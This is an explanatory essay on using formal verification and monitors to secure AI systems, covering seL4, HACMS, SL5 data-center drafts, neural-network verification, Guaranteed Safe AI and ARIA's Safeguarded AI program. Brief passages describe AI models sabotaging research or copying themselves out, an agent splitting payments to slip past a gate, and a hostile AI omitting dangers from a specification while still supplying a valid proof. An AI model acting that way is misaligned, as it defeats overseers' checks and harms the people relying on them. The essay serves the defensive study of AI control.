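Better reasons to invest in verification are that AI has made software flaws much easier to find, and that a company can't undo a theft of model weights with a patch, because it can't recall the copy. A proof removes a whole class of flaws before anyone has to find them one by one. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS and now works at RAND, and Byron Cook of AWS argue in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update* that formal methods can protect critical infrastructure against attackers who use AI. Both work for organizations that already spend money on formal methods.

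Verified isolation can also reduce the number of people a company has to trust. Saidi reports that even the most privileged operators of AWS's Nitro System have to use administrative tools that cannot reach customers' data. A proof that the isolation works makes it harder to use a software flaw to get around this restriction. But the company still has to trust the people who approve and configure the software and maintain the hardware.

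The counterargument is that attackers will avoid the verified part. Thiergart and colleagues want two people present in the most sensitive areas and closer background checks for staff with more access. They are unsure whether a private company's checks can ever be good enough against a state without government help. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) includes both sophisticated insiders and states in its threat model.

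Suppliers are just as difficult to secure. Thiergart and colleagues point out that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacturing can add a back door that bypasses every other protection. Under their draft, a company would test samples of accelerators before accepting a delivery, but a sample can miss a few altered chips.

For links between buildings, the draft requires two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, which protects against a flaw in one supplier's product. If both devices use the same cipher, a weakness in the cipher's mathematics could still defeat both.

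A system can also be unpredictable even when each part behaves exactly as proved, as Anjana Rajan, a former White House cybersecurity official, argued at the seL4 Summit. For example, Thiergart and colleagues describe how an attacker might leak data from an accelerator by combining operations that are each authorized. Current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. One remedy they suggest is to allow only programs verified not to leak data, alone or in combination.

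RAND's count of 38 attack routes isn't enough to decide how to divide a budget, because it doesn't show which routes attackers are most likely to use. For tests of AI agents, the 2026 incidents suggest starting with network settings and shared services, which cost much less to check than a new proof would cost to produce. At SL5, the attacker has the time and money to try every route, so software flaws could still be exploited even with good staff checks and correct settings.

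The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach the top security level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Companies could change network settings and access rules in six months, but they couldn't design new accelerators or construct shielded buildings, so the draft concentrates on measures that have to be planned years ahead. The draft also treats AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as a kind of insider threat. Most of the defenses against states would help against such models too, but this first draft includes no measures specifically for them.

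## Proving limits on what an AI system does

Isolation can keep an AI system away from resources it has no permission to use, but it doesn't control what the system does with the permissions it has. Limiting that requires a proof about the system's behavior. Some researchers have tried to prove properties of neural networks directly, but this is feasible only for fairly small networks and simple properties. Others leave the AI unverified and prove properties of a simpler program that checks its decisions.

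### Why a neural network is not like a kernel

seL4's programmers wrote each function to do a particular job, so the proof could match the code to a specification of that job. A neural network is also a program, and the code that runs it can be short. In a simple network, each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds the results and replaces negative numbers with zero. Almost everything interesting about the network's behavior comes from the weights, which the training process sets automatically. No designer chose each weight for a stated purpose, so there is no line-by-line design to check. Proving that the computer multiplies correctly would not establish that the network recognizes a stop sign.

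DARPA (2020) described machine learning as inherently unpredictable and lacking the mathematical framework needed to guarantee correctness. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, who directs a British research program on AI and formal verification, considers the difficulty mostly practical and points out that a neural network is a continuous function, which mathematics can describe exactly.

Even with unlimited computing power, proving that an AI system is harmless would require a formal definition of "harmless", and there is no agreed one. The seL4 integrity theorem can refer to a list of memory objects and who may change them, but whether an AI system's answer is harmless can depend on who asks. A correct answer about the fatal dose of a medicine could help a nurse and endanger someone else who typed the same question.

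### Small changes to an input

Local robustness is one property that researchers can state precisely. It means that small changes to an input do not change the network's output. Let *x*₀ be an input, such as a photo, for which the network outputs *c*, and let *ε* be the largest change allowed to any number in that input. The network is robust at *x*₀ if it outputs *c* for every input *x* with |*xᵢ* − *x*₀*ᵢ*| ≤ *ε* at every position *i*.

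Here is a tiny network with one input, *x*:

- *h*₁ = max(0, 2*x*)
- *h*₂ = max(0, 2*x* − 1)
- *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + 0.5

It answers "stop" if *y* is positive. Suppose the input is 0.5 and may change by up to 0.5, so *x* can be anything from 0 to 1. Then *h*₁ is between 0 and 2, and *h*₂ is between 0 and 1. The worst combination gives *y* = 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so these bounds don't prove robustness. But that combination can't occur, because *h*₁ and *h*₂ depend on the same *x*. Splitting the range in half solves the problem:

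- If *x* is between 0 and 0.5, then *h*₂ = 0, so *y* is at least 0.5.
- If *x* is between 0.5 and 1, then *h*₁ is at least 1 and *h*₂ is at most 1, so *y* is again at least 0.5.

The network therefore outputs "stop" for every input in the range. Leading verification tools also calculate bounds, though much tighter ones than these, and split the problem where the bounds are too loose. Splitting takes a lot of computation because each max(0, ...) whose outcome is uncertain can double the number of cases, much as each decision in a program can double the number of paths in symbolic execution.

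An annual competition compares the tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 sets of problems and rank seven tools. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The networks varied enormously in size:

| Task | Weights | Numbers in each input |
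|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Image classification with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classification with a larger network | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Photo classification with VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 |

These are the sizes of the networks that people entered, and a tool could run out of time on any of them. The VGG-16 problems range from changing one pixel to changing every pixel, so a proof about this 138-million-weight network may cover only a very small set of changes.

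Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify than simpler designs. The proposed transformer verification problems used networks cut down to two or three layers. Each number in the image could change by only 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. The two networks classified only about 60% and 62% of ordinary images correctly. A robustness proof guarantees that a network will give the same answer on nearly identical images, even if that answer is wrong, such as mistaking a truck for a ship.

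The seventh competition was held in Lisbon in 2026. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) again compared the tools' speed and the network sizes they could handle. One way to handle larger networks is to accept a weaker guarantee. The tool NNV has a statistical method that scales better than its exact analysis, but Kaulen and colleagues note that the method's guarantees are only probabilistic.

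A language model with a trillion weights would be about 7,000 times the size of VGG-16. Local robustness would also be a poor requirement for such a model, even if someone could prove it, because adding the word "not" to a question is a small edit that should often change the answer.

### Checking the decisions instead

The HACMS geofence could override a dangerous command without determining why it was dangerous, so a monitor like it would work equally well if the command came from a neural network. Ammann describes a more general arrangement with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. The main controller can be an unverified AI, as long as the backup takes over in time.

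Suppose an AI drives a vehicle straight toward a boundary *d* meters away at speed *v*. The AI can accelerate by at most *A*, the backup controller can always brake at *b*, and the monitor checks the situation every *t* seconds. It lets the AI drive until the next check only if

*vt* + ½*At*² + (*v* + *At*)² / 2*b* ≤ *d*.

The first two terms are the farthest the vehicle can travel before the next check, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. With *v* = 10 meters per second, *A* = 2, *b* = 5 and *t* = 0.5, the left side is 5 + 0.25 + 12.1 = 17.35 meters. The AI keeps control with 20 meters left, but the backup controller brakes with only 17.

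The proof goes from one check to the next. It assumes that at the first check the vehicle can stop before the boundary. If the condition holds, then at the next check the vehicle will still be able to stop in time, whatever the AI does in between. If the condition fails, the backup controller brakes immediately and stops the vehicle in time. The vehicle therefore never crosses the boundary. The proof uses nothing about the AI except its maximum acceleration, so engineers can retrain or replace the AI without a new proof.

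The guarantee depends on correct values for *A* and *b*, accurate sensors, and a design in which no command can bypass the monitor. The HACMS red team got an air vehicle past its geofence, and a badly written rule would let an AI do the same. Even inside the permitted area, the AI could film the wrong house or collide with another drone.

Software agents can have similar gates. A company's gate might allow an agent to pay only approved suppliers and block any payment over $100. If the limit applies to each payment separately, the agent can send $1,000 as ten payments. A daily limit would fix that, but the gate would still let the agent pay a fake invoice in an approved supplier's name, because it cannot detect that the invoice is fake.

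### DARPA's Assured Autonomy program

Through its Assured Autonomy program, DARPA tried to extend assurance to vehicles that use machine learning. In slides for prospective applicants, DARPA described the existing methods as "applicable only to non-learning systems operating in well-characterized environments." These methods assume that a system stops changing when it enters service. The program instead aimed for "continual assurance", in which engineers make a provisional safety case during design, then keep checking and updating it while the system runs.

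Collins Aerospace and the University of Minnesota, which had both worked on HACMS, joined a team that also included Stanford University and the Kestrel Institute. The team extended the HACMS idea of contracts between components to cover learned components, and worked on generating monitors to run alongside those components.

*Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists an assurance architecture and a toolbox among the program's outcomes. DARPA released both through an online research community. The paper also lists workshops, publications and a competition in neural-network verification, apparently the one described above. These outcomes gave researchers tools and a way to compare methods, but they don't show how well a vehicle with learned components would withstand attackers like those in HACMS.

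### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper by David Dalrymple and others, describes a family of approaches that each have three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper limit on the chance of a violation, that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The approach allows a set of world models instead of one, so a guarantee can cover several possibilities about how the world works.

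In a simplified example, an AI controls the water level in a tank. The level starts 1 centimeter above normal, and the tank overflows at 100 centimeters above normal. In the world model, the level is equally likely to rise or fall by 1 centimeter each minute until it returns to normal or the tank overflows. The specification limits the chance of an overflow to 1%.

The verifier can use a certificate, a function *V* that measures danger. Here *V*(*L*) = *L*/100, where *L* is the level in centimeters above normal. It has three important properties:

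- *V* is never negative.
- *V* = 1 when the tank overflows.
- On average, *V* does not increase from one minute to the next, because ½ × (*L* + 1)/100 + ½ × (*L* − 1)/100 = *L*/100.

By a theorem of probability, the chance of an overflow is then at most the starting value of *V*, 1/100. Finding a suitable *V* for a complicated system can be very hard, but checking one is much easier. Ammann proposes that AI do the search and a small, trusted program do the checking, the same division of labor as with AI-written proofs in Lean.

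The guarantee covers only what happens in the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore calls for a world model that includes every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution. For instance, a model of the tank might have to include a failed pump, but not the tank's color.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

The largest program to take up this idea is Safeguarded AI, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started in mid-2024 and plans to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the program's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple was the program's first director.

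ARIA's program originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA also hoped to build consensus that powerful AI should run only behind such gatekeepers. It divided the work into mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. Nine teams received funding for the applications in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

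ARIA changed course twice. In November 2025 it canceled the machine-learning part and moved the £18 million set aside for it, almost a third of the budget, to the mathematical tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Commercial models seemed likely to acquire the necessary skills soon anyway, and Dalrymple thought the selection would probably have ended without a winner.

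ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems and shifted its focus to cybersecurity. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan relied partly on the possibility that companies would not make AI with dangerous uses openly available, which ARIA now considers ruled out. Ammann, who took over as director, also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

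The new direction is much closer to HACMS, whose founder, Kathleen Fisher, later left RAND to become ARIA's chief executive. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a £20 million call for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, offering each team about £2.5 to £3.5 million. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, the teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a central red team will attack each verified system. By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to code on Android devices.

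Results so far are mostly groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that several theory projects have closed while others continue, including one at the University of Birmingham on certificates like *V* above. In the applications part, the startup HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. No project appears to have published a quantitative safety guarantee for an AI system in everyday use or a result from the central red team.

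The changes make the program more likely to produce something useful before it ends, because software offers quick feedback and HACMS had already shown that the approach could work. But they also mean the program may never properly test its original idea. If the cybersecurity projects succeed, they will show that AI can help verify software, which would be only indirect evidence that a gatekeeper could control an AI running a power grid. ARIA stopped the earlier work because AI had advanced faster than expected, so the cancellation isn't evidence that the mathematics failed.

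### Objections and replies

The most basic objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody has an adequate model of the physical and social world. Even small errors in the model can matter. In the tank example, if the level rises 51% of the time instead of the assumed 50%, the chance of an overflow is about 4% instead of 1%. If it rises 60% of the time, the chance is 33%.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the model doesn't have to be complete and can deliberately overstate what might go wrong. The engineers could allow for any chance of a rise up to 51% and accept a limit of 4%. This works well for a tank or a vehicle, where people can measure the important quantities and put reasonable limits on them, but it doesn't help much with dangers the engineers never thought of. If they see a 1% chance that the model omits an important danger, a proof that limits the risk within the model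 to one in a million still leaves an overall limit of about 1%.

The reply is even weaker for the social world. A world model for a general assistant would have to cover what people do after reading the assistant's answers. If a cautious model allowed for anything a reader might do, almost any answer could lead to harm, and a gate that required proof of safety would block nearly all of them. A less cautious model would need reliable predictions about millions of people.

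A second objection is that the specification may leave out something important, as happened with the geofence. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make a related point about software in *The proof is in the spec*. An Anthropic engineer had used Claude to formalize some of the company's code, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells formal verification, agree that the bugs were real but argue that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct. They write that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to the specification, the model and the assumptions.

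Ammann largely accepts this. According to the program's revised plan, trust will rest mainly on specifications and assumptions, so the program funds tools that help people find missing cases and hidden assumptions. The plan also covers how the people affected could help decide which risks are acceptable. One proposed kind of specification limits how much an AI may increase the chance of harm compared with doing nothing. If 2% of patients would have complications without an AI's treatment plan and 2.1% would have them with it, the increase is 0.1 percentage points. This avoids blaming the AI for harm that would have happened anyway, but people still have to decide what counts as a complication and whether the list of complications is complete.

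AI could also help write the world model and the specification, but an unreliable or hostile AI could leave out a danger and still supply a valid proof. Ammann lists the reliability and alignment of AI models as an open question for the program, because they will affect how much work people can delegate to AI.

Proofs may also fail to cover the system people use. One set of competition problems involves a neural network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Verifying it for every possible image would be impractical, so researchers attached a second network that generates images from four numbers. Two give the aircraft's position and heading, and the other two represent changes in the surroundings. A proof then has to cover only four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. But the proof applies only to images the second network can generate, and a real camera might capture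 a puddle or a shadow that never appears in them.

Software can have the same problem. EconoTimes reports that the proofs Anthropic and Theorem produced for 123 libraries concern code compiled for a RISC-V processor. A typical laptop has a different kind of processor and runs different machine code, so the proofs don't directly cover the copies of those libraries on that laptop.

To deal with changing conditions, Ammann proposes continually checking, while the system runs, whether its observations still fit the model. This helps if there is a safe way to respond. A ground vehicle can usually stop when its sensor readings do not fit the model, but an aircraft in flight cannot. Ammann also says there must be evidence that a proof applies to the version of the system in use. This is particularly important for neural networks, because further training changes the weights and can invalidate a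 proof about them.

### Narrow settings and open-ended assistants

These objections apply with very different force depending on what the AI does:

| Setting | Possible specification | What the proof has to model | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written code | The program never crashes | Processor and operating system | Wrong answers |
| Controller with known physics | The drone returns to stable flight | Motion of the drone, limits on wind | Errors in the model of motion |
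| Agent behind a gate | Only approved actions | The software the agent can use | Harmful use of approved actions |
| Open-ended assistant | None agreed | People and society | Most of what matters |

AI-written code is the easiest case because the program can run without the AI. People can verify the finished program like any other, and the proof remains valid however the AI behaves later.

Controllers are harder to verify because the proof must cover the network and the physics together. For the competition's drone problem, researchers trained a small network to imitate the drone's motion so that the verification tools would not have to handle the more complicated equations of the drone itself. A proof that the imitation is stable applies to the real drone only if the imitation is accurate enough. Engineers can at least measure the difference in flight tests.

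For open-ended assistants, proponents can avoid defining "harmless" by giving up on verifying free conversation and letting powerful AI act only where a gatekeeper can check the results. For example, an AI might propose a schedule for a power grid, but operators would use it only with a proof that no line is overloaded. This would be safer than acting on the AI's advice directly, but it would rule out many things people want from an assistant. It would also require companies not to offer the same AI without a gatekeeper, and ARIA has concluded that they already offer it without one.
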